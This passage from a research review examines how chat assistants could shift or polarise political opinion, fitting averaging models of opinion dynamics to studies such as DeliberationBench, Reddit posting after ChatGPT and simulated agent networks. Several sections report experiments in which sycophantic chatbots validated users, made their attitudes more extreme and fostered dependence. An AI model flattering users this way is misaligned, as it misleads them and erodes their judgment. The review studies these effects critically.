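In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) studied conversations closer to ordinary advice. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals on a topic such as tax, climate or the regulation of chatbots, and the rest discussed travel. The models had instructions to act as discussion partners and had no side to argue for. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44 per cent of participants said afterwards that their views had changed.

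Hewitt and colleagues compared the results with those of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the same proposals in small groups. Average opinion on each proposal tended to move in the same direction as in the polls, but the effects on disagreement differed.

| Change on a scale from 0 to 10 | Deliberative polls | Conversations with a model |
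|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 |
| Standard deviation of opinion, US policy questions | −0.13 | +0.11 |

The change of 0.03 in the partisan gap is indistinguishable from zero. Its p-value of 0.71 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.15 points, so the conversations could have narrowed the gap by about a tenth of a point. With β at 0.16 and m at 0.36, the averaging model predicts that one conversation would narrow a one-point gap by 0.10, which is compatible with the data, and a two-point gap by 0.20, which probably isn't.

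The increase in the standard deviation is harder to explain by simple averaging. If everyone gives the assistant the same weight and m is below 1, opinions should become less spread out. They could become more spread out if the models exaggerated users' views, but also if users happened to hear different arguments or if some were easier to persuade than others. The increase was not significantly larger than in the group that discussed travel (p = 0.07), so some of it may also be due to people answering the same question less consistently the second time.

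Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be why the models did not narrow disagreement, though they did not test this. A deliberative poll also has people meet opponents in person, gives them more information and takes longer. Whatever the reason, the contrast supports the earlier warning about assistants that replace cross-group conversation.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for polarisation. Its three experiments, with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models, compared sycophantic chatbots, which validated users' opinions, with disagreeable ones, which challenged them. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect, as in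 Hruschka and Appel's experiments.

In the averaging model, the sycophantic chatbots acted as if m were above 1, since exact mirroring (m = 1) would have left opinions unchanged. Rathje and colleagues found that the one-sided presentation of facts made opinions more extreme, while validation made people enjoy the conversations. A left-wing user who supports legal marijuana for one reason may finish the conversation with four more, even if the chatbot's stated position is no stronger than the user's.

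This finding is a problem for the values of m taken from audits, which score the position an answer expresses. An answer that scores the same as the user's position could still push the user further in that direction. The finding fits Chandra and colleagues' model better, since their simulated users treat each agreeable reply as new evidence. But the finding doesn't show how often ordinary assistants are this one-sided when the user merely seems left-wing or right-wing.

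Agreement may also affect how much people rely on an assistant. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Users who can choose their assistant may therefore give the most weight to the one that agrees with them, so β could rise with m. Stated preferences are more mixed. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes respondents who said they wanted chatbots to challenge and correct them more.

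Sycophancy has similar effects outside politics. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single sycophantic conversation made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict. They also became more convinced that they were right, according to Tech Policy Press' *What research says about AI sycophancy*. If the same happens with political opinions, sycophantic assistants would change the message users hear and might also make users give other people's views less weight, which would lower the cross-group weight c.

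### Political discussion after ChatGPT's release

Evidence about whole populations is scarcer and mixed. In John Burn-Murdoch's Financial Times analysis, chatbots nudged people from extreme positions towards moderate ones. But *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) reports that political discussion on Reddit became more polarised after ChatGPT appeared.

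Wang and colleagues analysed 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 users in Reddit's largest political forum. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), based on whether its phrases were more common in Democrats' or Republicans' speeches in Congress. To remove seasonal patterns, they compared the change in scores after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the change over the same months a year earlier.

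Liberal-leaning authors' comments became 0.003 more liberal, and conservative-leaning authors' comments became 0.003 more conservative. These shifts are tiny relative to the scale, but most comments score near zero, and Wang and colleagues calculate that the shift would move a median comment into the most extreme 30 per cent on its side. Comments also became slightly less toxic and hostile.

The shift in slant was concentrated among people who seldom posted, whose writing also changed most in ways typical of AI-generated text. Wang and colleagues argue that these people used ChatGPT to write replies, and that it tended to echo the post being answered, whichever side the user was on. This reinforced shared views in replies to their own side and moderated disagreement in replies to the other side, but the reinforcement was stronger. In this account, the net effect depends on how much the two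 sides talk to each other, as it does in the averaging model.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself, because it relies on a detector of AI-written comments. The detector gave the average comment only a 28.6 per cent probability of being human-written, although about three-quarters of the months compared came before ChatGPT existed. Wang and colleagues reply that individual errors should average out over millions of comments, but that holds only if the errors are unrelated to the patterns they are studying. A detector might, for example, be more likely to flag comments that repeat the wording of the post above them. The main comparison doesn't use the detector, and tests with earlier dates, including the date of the 2022 midterm elections, did not produce the same polarisation. However, the comparison covers only one forum and the first three months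 after ChatGPT's release.

Neither analysis shows directly that users' beliefs changed. Burn-Murdoch's is better evidence of how chatbots answer than of what regular users come to believe. Wang and colleagues stress that they measured what people posted, and that liberal authors may have written more liberal comments without becoming more liberal. The two findings are compatible, because an assistant could give moderate answers to direct questions and still help its users write more partisan posts, which would influence readers who had never consulted it.

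### Fifty thousand simulated discussions

Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, using language models to play both the people and the assistant. Each simulated person gave a rating from 1 to 5 with a brief explanation. They then heard from a contact and, in most conditions, from the assistant, and answered again. This continued for seven rounds, and each person remembered the last four interactions.

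Grisold and Schneider instructed the assistant to agree, disagree or stay neutral. They gave it either no information about the person, the person's profile (such as their religion) or the person's last answer. Some groups had four very similar people, while others had seven people with more varied backgrounds. They measured influence as the difference between the final average rating with and without the assistant.

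| Assistant | Mixed groups | Similar people only |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no information about the person | 0.069 | 0.123 |
| Disagrees, no information about the person | 0.123 | 0.128 |
| Disagrees, knows the person's last answer | 0.098 | – |
| Disagrees, knows the person's profile | 0.211 | – |

A neutral assistant had almost twice as much influence in groups of similar people. The averaging model does the same, because a neutral answer has more effect when people rarely hear the other side. With λ = 0.1, β = 0.1 and an initial gap of 0.6, an assistant that gives everyone the same answer reduces the lasting gap by 0.22 when c is 0.01, but only by 0.04 when c is 0.1.

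Knowing someone's profile also increased the assistant's influence much more than knowing their opinion did, but only when the assistant had instructions to agree or disagree. This suggests that group information could affect β as well as m, if it helps an assistant choose arguments that a particular kind of person finds convincing.

None of this shows whether the assistants homogenised or polarised opinion. Grisold and Schneider acknowledge that they measured the size of the influence, not its direction. Their measure also compares average ratings, so if an assistant moved two camps equally far in opposite directions, the shifts would cancel out and the measured influence would be zero.

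Researchers can use simulated people to work out what a set of assumptions implies and which conditions are worth testing on real people. They can't use them to measure how much weight real people give an assistant, because a simulated person's openness to influence is a property of the language model. In debates run by Jiang and colleagues between a person and a model, the model changed its position more than the person did, so a population of models may be too easy to persuade. Grisold and Schneider also warn that simulations understate the differences between people who share an identity, and they present their results as hypotheses to test with human participants.

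### How large is β?

The experiments with people give rough values of β, if we assume how far users were from the position that the chatbot argued for.

| Evidence | Movement | Distance from the chatbot's position | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion on political issues, 0–100 scale | 10 | 50–70 (assumed) | 0.14–0.20 |
| Debates in Jiang and colleagues, five-point scale | At least 0.56 | 3.46 (measured) | At least 0.16 |
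| Open conversation in Velez and colleagues, five-point scale | 0.49 | 2–3 (assumed) | 0.16–0.25 |
| Eight weeks of covert arguments in Velez and colleagues | 0.05 | 2–3 (assumed) | 0.02–0.03 |

A β of 0.1 or 0.2, as in the earlier examples, is therefore plausible for one conversation devoted to a political question, but probably too high for an average week. The covert arguments imply a weekly β of only 0.002 to 0.004, and most people rarely raise any given political topic themselves. On the platform built by Velez and colleagues, immigration came up in 0.3 per cent of conversations and abortion in 0.04 per cent. Someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss immigration about once every 33 weeks and abortion about once every five years.

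A small weekly β can still matter if people influence one another just as slowly. If everyone hears the same answer and gives it a weekly weight of 0.002, a weekly cross-group weight of 0.01 means the gap between groups halves in 31 weeks, instead of 34 without the assistant. With a cross-group weight of 0.001, it halves in 173 weeks instead of 346. The experiments measure how far an assistant moves people, but not how far friends and relatives would have moved them on the same question over the same period, so the assistant's relative influence is unknown.

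### Whether the effects last

In a side test, Velez and colleagues also paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. A version that presented social media favourably shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of this remained three weeks later. Effects on feelings towards the parties may be less durable. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, almost all the effects had disappeared after a month, except that people who had met a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them still saw themselves as further from that party on the issue.

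If 60 per cent of a shift remains after three weeks and it keeps fading at the same rate, half is gone after about four weeks. The next table assumes this rate of fading, a β of 0.2 for each conversation, and a user who always hears the same answer. It shows the user's long-run position as a share of the distance from their original opinion to the answer.

| Conversations about the topic | Just after a conversation | Just before the next one |
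|---|---|---|
| Every week | 62% | 52% |
| Every four weeks | 34% | 17% |
| Every 33 weeks | 20% | 0.1% |

The effects of rare conversations don't add up, because each has almost vanished before the next conversation begins, whereas someone who asks about marijuana every week could end up more than halfway to the assistant's answer. The assistant would then mostly influence a minority of users who often discuss politics with it, but Velez and colleagues note that politically engaged people tend to be the hardest to persuade.

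These figures are uncertain because the estimate after three weeks is compatible with anything from a small fraction of the effect to all of it. The calculation also assumes that the twentieth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which the experiments by Takács and colleagues give reason to doubt.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies follows people for months while an assistant gives different political groups different answers. Velez and colleagues come closest, but their chatbot opposed every participant. Other long experiments concern personal matters. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people sought advice from personalised or ordinary models for five days. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, included a three-week study of sycophancy and close relationships.

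The missing experiment would randomly assign left-wing and right-wing users to an assistant that gives everyone the same answer, one that mirrors each user's own opinion, one that answers according to the user's group, or no assistant. It would run for at least a year and record both the assistant's answers and users' opinions. Users would also have to be free to choose how often they asked about politics, or the experiment would overestimate how much they rely on the assistant.

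A study with the same precision per person as Velez and colleagues' would need about 5,600 people to complete it, compared with their 2,566, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the 0.034 standard deviations they found. It would need more if it compared four conditions. Even then, it would measure only the effect on users themselves. To find out whether users' opinions spread to friends and relatives, researchers would have to assign whole social circles or towns to the same assistant and survey people who never used it.

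## How an assistant differs from a member of a network

Estimates of reliance and mirroring are useful only if an assistant can be included in the average with friends and relatives. Ann, Ben and Cleo in the first example each hold one opinion, state it to everyone who listens, and revise it after every round. A chat assistant differs on all three points and on several others. Modellers can handle most of these differences by changing the formula, but some break the link between the position an assistant takes and the opinions its users end up with.

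### A rule for answering

Ben's opinion on legalising marijuana is 0.3, whoever asks, whereas an assistant has trained habits and written instructions that turn a question and its context into an answer. The April version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) uses "guideline" for an instruction that contextual cues or a user's history can override without an explicit request. For example, the guideline against swearing lapses if a user asks for the speech of a realistic pirate. The October version (OpenAI, 2025) combines fixed rules with defaults that users or developers can change.

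A defender of the analogy can reply that people also adapt what they say to their listeners, and that a formula can include a rule as easily as a number. Tsirtsis and colleagues use a function to represent the AI that edits posts, and the mirroring model likewise represents the assistant by a function of m and a0. As long as m is between 0 and 1, the groups still end up agreeing, as they would with an ordinary source whose opinion never changed.

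Under other rules, a small change in starting opinions can decide whether groups agree fully or stay permanently divided. Suppose an assistant sorts users into two types on a scale from −1 to 1, answering 0.5 to anyone above 0 and −0.5 to anyone below it. Let c = 0.1 and β = 0.2. Groups that start at 0.6 and 0.1 both hear 0.5 and eventually agree on it. If the second group starts at −0.1 instead, it hears −0.5, and the groups settle 0.56 apart. In the DeGroot model, by contrast, a small change in starting opinions can cause only a small change in the outcome.

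An assistant's rule can also change while everyone's opinions stay the same. When Tsirtsis and colleagues added increasingly conservative viewpoints before their editing instructions, the models' bias in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed. A modeller therefore has to treat a0 as a setting that a developer can change suddenly.

### Millions of private conversations

Unlike a friend, an assistant can talk to millions of people a day. If everyone relies on it to the same degree, its influence does not shrink as society grows, which violates Golub and Jackson's condition for an accurate consensus.

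Averaging models can already represent broadcasters, and Proskurnikov and Tempo note that even a person's anchor can come from the media or other "communication sources". The same mathematics can represent an assistant with a wide reach by giving it a large weight in many people's averages.

An assistant's reach makes its effects harder to measure. Suppose half of a population uses an assistant that gives everyone the same answer, with a reliance of 0.1, and the other half never uses it. Everyone has an anchor of λ = 0.1 and otherwise listens to the whole population equally. In the long run, the assistant's answer makes up 34 per cent of a user's opinion and 28 per cent of a non-user's, and starting opinions make up the rest. A study comparing the two groups would find a difference of six percentage points and miss most of the assistant's influence, because users pass it on to non-users.

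Privacy does not change the formula, which includes only what each person hears, but it can make a slant harder to notice. If Ben told Ann that marijuana was harmless and told Cleo that it was dangerous, Ann and Cleo would probably find out by comparing notes. Two users of an assistant may never see each other's conversations, so they have less chance to correct for answers that differ by group. When a friend repeats an answer that both of them got from the same assistant, they may also take it as independent confirmation. People in DeGroot's model already make that mistake, since they give a friend's view the same weight however the friend formed it.

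### New versions instead of steady revision

Ben revises his opinion after every round. A language model's training normally stays fixed until the next release, so between releases its default position acts as a source with a fixed opinion. Only the context changes from day to day, so an assistant with a memory of its users can start mirroring someone new at once without any change to its default.

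The timing of updates can matter a great deal. Suppose the assistant adopts its users' current average opinion at each update. The table shows how much of the users' final shared opinion comes from the assistant's first answer.

| Weekly reliance β | Updates every week | Updates once a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 99.6% |
| 0.002 | 0.2% | 10% |

With yearly updates and heavy reliance, users adopt the old answer almost completely before the new version learns from them, so the new version learns the same answer. In the second row, which uses the low weekly reliance implied by the eight-week experiment with covert arguments, the first answer has much less influence. Whether this influence is harmful depends on how good the answer was. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, it was good enough to make slow updating an advantage.

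*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses a related loop, in which a model learns in rounds from outputs that users have selected, while its outputs also shift what users prefer. If the model learns only from those outputs, one of them can dominate permanently if it starts with a large enough advantage. The paper proves that mixing in a fixed set of reference data prevents this collapse and leads to a stable balance.

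New releases of real assistants don't simply adopt their users' average opinion, because developers choose the training data and instructions. For instance, Grok's answers on abortion changed sharply between the two versions Timoneda tested. A mathematical model could represent such changes by giving each release a different fixed answer, but nobody could predict those answers from users' opinions.

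### Refusals

In the earlier calculations, users relied on other people instead when an assistant refused to answer, but that isn't the only possibility. Suppose a user and all their friends are at 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the user's reliance on the assistant is 0.2. The assistant answered 0.2 last month and refuses to answer today.

- If the assistant drops out of the average, the user stays at 0.6.
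- If the user remembers last month's answer, they move to 0.52.
- If the user treats the refusal as a neutral answer, they move to 0.48.

People keep quiet about politics too, and modellers already have ways of dealing with silence. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) simulated discussions between language models and carried forward an agent's previous opinion whenever it had posted nothing new.

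Users may also infer something about the assistant from a refusal. If a right-wing user learns that the assistant answered a left-wing friend's question but refused theirs, they may conclude that it opposes people like them and trust it less on every subject. Modellers can include that reaction in an averaging model only by making up a number for it. To find out what users infer, researchers could have an assistant refuse some of them at random and survey them afterwards.

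### Arguments as well as positions

Averaging models assume that only a person's position matters, not the arguments behind it. Suppose instead that a person's opinion is the number of arguments they know for legalisation, minus the number they know against, divided by the total. A left-wing user who knows three arguments for and one against is at 0.5, and a right-wing user who knows one for and three against is at −0.5.

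Under the averaging formula, an assistant that takes each user's own position should leave both the left-wing and the right-wing user where they are. But suppose it defends that position with three arguments the user hadn't heard. The left-wing user now has six arguments for their side and one against, which puts them at 0.71, and the right-wing user is at −0.71. The gap between them has grown from 1 to 1.43. With a reliance of 0.2, the formula could move the left-wing user that far only if the assistant's answer to them were 1.57, which is above the scale's maximum of 1.

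If the assistant instead gives both users the same six new arguments, three on each side, their opinions move to 0.2 and −0.2. If the users already know every argument, neither approach changes their opinions. A second conversation that repeats the same arguments would therefore have no effect, whereas the averaging formula gives it the same weight as the first.

Friends also exchange arguments, so this objection applies to the whole averaging approach. The usual defence is that a speaker's position summarises their arguments well if people mostly hear arguments in proportion to the speaker's own leaning. That assumption is less safe for an assistant, which can produce a dozen arguments for either side on request, whatever its default position. The experiments in which one-sided facts made people more extreme suggest that this difference matters in practice.

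Even an assistant's position may change when the assistant puts it into words. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) gives each agent a numerical belief and finds that language models distort it when they express it as text. The two GPT models exaggerated beliefs in both directions, Llama-4-Scout shifted all of them downwards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mainly exaggerated the negative ones. Two assistants with the same underlying position could therefore have different effects on readers.

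### Users choose the question and the assistant

Users of an assistant choose what to ask, whereas everyone in an averaging model hears about the same topic in every round. A left-wing user may ask whether prohibition has failed, and a right-wing user whether marijuana harms teenagers. An assistant could answer both questions accurately, and give the same answers whoever asked, yet each user would get more support for their own side. Audits that hold the question fixed cannot detect this, so they may understate how much the answers people receive depend on their opinions.

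Users also choose between assistants. Suppose one assistant always answers 0.5 and another always answers −0.5. Probine and colleagues use a standard formula for preferring similar views, which makes the weight on a source proportional to exp(−γ × distance), so a larger γ means a stronger preference. If users at 0.3 and −0.3 divide their reliance between the two assistants by this formula, they hear the following answers on average.

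| Preference for agreement γ | User at 0.3 hears | User at −0.3 hears | Equivalent m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.27 | −0.27 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 1.5 |

Neither product mirrors anyone, so an audit of either would find an m of 0. Users' choice of product alone produces the mirroring, and a strong enough preference produces exaggeration.

There is some evidence for such a preference. The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* reports that participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic replies as more trustworthy and said they were more likely to return to that AI with similar questions. However, they stated this intention after one conversation, and habit, price or an employer's choice of software may matter more.

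People choose their friends too, and these models have included homophily from the start. The models would need to let a user's reliance on the assistant depend on how well its answer matches the user's opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues simulate something similar in a variant of their model, where people adopt or abandon the AI depending on the social influence they receive.

### Do language models favour their own group?

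A member of a network also listens to others, and may give some speakers less weight because of their group. *LLMs Trust Their Own*, by Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, tested whether language models do this. In each trial, a model was given a question with one correct answer and saw seven other participants all give the same wrong answer. The researchers told the model which group it belonged to and labelled the others as members of the same group or a different one. The groups were AI systems and humans, different model families, or simply Blue and Green.

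The table gives averages from *LLMs Trust Their Own* for 12 open-weight models on nine tasks. Conformity is the share of trials in which a model switched from its own answer to the wrong one.

| Source of the wrong answer | Immediate answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No groups mentioned | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| In-group majority | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Out-group majority | 7.6% | 5.6% |

The pattern resembles the human results of Abrams and colleagues, but the in-group effect is much smaller. Conformity to the out-group fell most, to 4.2 per cent, with the least meaningful labels, Blue and Green. When models reasoned step by step, an in-group or out-group majority no longer had a statistically significant average effect, and only small differences between Blue and Green remained.

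Humans were the exception among out-groups, since models followed a human majority in 11.8 per cent of trials, not significantly less often than when nobody mentioned groups. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training which rewards deference to people may cancel the models' tendency to give out-groups less weight. Alternatively, the models may already assume that unlabelled participants are human, in which case the baseline also measures conformity to humans.

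Models also reacted differently from people when one other participant gave the right answer. In Asch's experiments, one such ally cut conformity from about 32 to 5.5 per cent. When models faced a wrong in-group majority, a correct ally from the out-group raised conformity from 16.7 to 21.4 per cent.

These results are about how much weight models give to other speakers, while group-dependent answers are about what models tell users. A model could be biased in one role but not the other. The trials had no left-wing or right-wing users, and the paper distinguishes conformity to peers from sycophancy towards users. If an assistant consulted other models before replying and trusted models from its own family too much, it could pass the same error on to every user. That would shift its default position, a0, without making it mirror any user's views.

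Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea (2025), in *Mind the (Belief) Gap*, found a stronger preference for like-minded people when models played characters. They recreated a 1966 study in which participants met four people, two who agreed with them and two who disagreed, then picked two for coffee or as future colleagues. The human participants picked the two who agreed with them 20 to 40 per cent of the time for coffee and around 60 per cent of the time for work. Across the same settings, three language models averaged between 66 and 93 per cent. In another test, agents with political personas could consult a like-minded source that was right half the time or an opposing one that was right 80 per cent of the time. They chose the like-minded source in at least 70 per cent of cases, although the task had nothing to do with politics. Again, the models were choosing whom to listen to, and the researchers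 had assigned the personas.

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) tested for "us versus them" bias in what models themselves write. They had 77 models complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are". Among models that could simply continue the text, the odds of a positive sentence were 93 per cent higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115 per cent higher after "They are". In human-written web text, the figures were 68 and 70 per cent. Models trained on human preferences, as most consumer assistants are, tended to show less bias. Further training on partisan tweets sharply increased the bias, but not if the researchers first removed sentences that praised "us" or attacked "them".

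The bias also appears in real conversations. In *New Research Finds Large Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Bias*, Iyer (2024) reports that chatbots' "We are" sentences were 80 per cent more likely to be positive, and their "They are" sentences 57 per cent more likely to be negative. Users' own sentences showed a similar in-group bias and a stronger out-group bias, with "They are" sentences 158 per cent more likely to be negative. But "we" can refer to a company, a nation or humanity, and the measure doesn't compare what chatbots tell left-wing and right-wing users. Even if the assistant gave everyone the same position on marijuana, hostile language about outsiders could increase dislike between groups, which averaging models leave out.

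### Averaging models fitted to language models

Several teams have tested whether language models update their opinions as members of a network do. They had copies of a model discuss a topic, converted the posts into numbers and fitted an averaging formula to them.

A close fit to the DeGroot formula is weak evidence that agents average their opinions. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five agents discuss what kind of person "Noah" is, a fictional topic on which training should matter little. Over 20 rounds, the formula matched DeepSeek V3 almost perfectly (total error 0.0087) but Mistral Large much less well (1.10). He and colleagues estimated the influence weights from the same discussions that they used to judge the fit. Also, once a group agrees and its opinions stop changing, any set of averaging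 weights will fit it.

On real topics, averaging predicts how fast agents agree much better than what they agree on. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, 20 agents discussed subjects such as bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. Disagreement halved about as fast as the network's weights implied. But the DeGroot formula correctly predicted whether agents would end up for, neutral or against only 32 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Agents tended to drift against bitcoin and in favour of veganism.

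Probine and colleagues show what plain averaging misses. They add a built-in opinion, b, towards which a model tends on a given topic:

next opinion = w_a × (weighted average of opinions heard) + w_0 × (starting opinion) + w_b × b

The three weights sum to 1, and the average includes the agent's own current opinion. Probine and colleagues fitted this formula to networks of 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines and gun control, then tested it on separate discussions. Including b reduced the error in predicted average opinion by up to 88 per cent. Anchoring and a preference for similar views added very little.

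The pull towards b is strong. Across three models and three topics, w_b ranged from 0.17 to 0.37, while w_0 never exceeded 0.04. In the long run, b accounts for w_b / (w_b + w_0) of an agent's opinion, or between 88 and 100 per cent. The agents behave as if each were also consulting a source whose opinion is always b. Probine and colleagues caution that b may partly reflect their prompts or their method of scoring posts, not just the model's training.

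*Redundancy Is Not Independence* separates this built-in drift from the effect of discussion by comparing groups of 25 agents with the same agents writing alone, seeing only their own earlier replies. The solitary agents lost 44 per cent of their variance in opinion on average. Groups ended with even less variance in 98 of 108 comparisons. In 53 of the group runs, every agent that held a position finished on the same side. The starting positions were balanced around neutral, so ordinary averaging among equally influential agents would have led to the middle.

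The network's structure still has some effect. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) let agents accept, reject or ignore one another's arguments about whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. An agent moved one step towards the other's opinion if it accepted the argument and one step away if it rejected it. Less homophily made agreement easier, as Golub and Jackson's results would suggest, but the two LLMs tested behaved differently on similar networks.

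None of this is good evidence about human publics. Copies of one model share a built-in opinion, so they can agree without influencing one another, but voters have no such shared default. The human evidence supports anchoring as a cause of lasting disagreement, yet anchoring almost disappears in the networks Probine and colleagues studied. This may be partly a measurement artefact. When *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* set agents' stubbornness in advance and then estimated it from their text, the estimates ranked the agents correctly but were all too low. Probine and colleagues warn against using language models in place of people without separate validation.

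These networks also don't show how a language model responds to users. A model drifts back to its default among copies of itself, but assistants have tended to become more sycophantic in long conversations with people. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) calls models that combine humans and AI agents the most critical next step for this research. Such models would need to represent the two behaviours separately.

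### Which differences undo the analogy

A difference between an assistant and a network member changes only the numbers in the model if opinions still depend on who hears which position and how much weight they give it. The analogy fails if two answers that express the same position, and that a user relies on equally, can move that user in opposite directions.

| Difference | Change to the model | Effect on the analogy |
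|---|---|---|
| Reaches millions in private | A source with weight in many people's averages | Numbers only |
| Changes with releases | A fixed answer that jumps on release dates | Numbers only |
| Has a rule for answering | An answer that depends on the user | Numbers only for partial mirroring; agreement can fail if the rule sorts users into types |
| Users choose questions and products | Reliance and answers that depend on the user's opinion | Still averaging, but the groups may never agree |
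| Refuses | Drop the answer, or keep the last one | Numbers only, unless users read the refusal as a message |
| Gives arguments | Track the arguments each user knows | Undoes it |

Sorting rules and selective users make agreement less likely, but so do the biased listeners already included in some models. Arguments are different because no value of β or m can represent them in every case. An assistant that agrees with a user may leave their opinion unchanged or make it more extreme, depending on whether its reasons are new to them. Audits would therefore have to record the arguments in each answer as well as its position, and experiments would have to measure which of those arguments users already knew.
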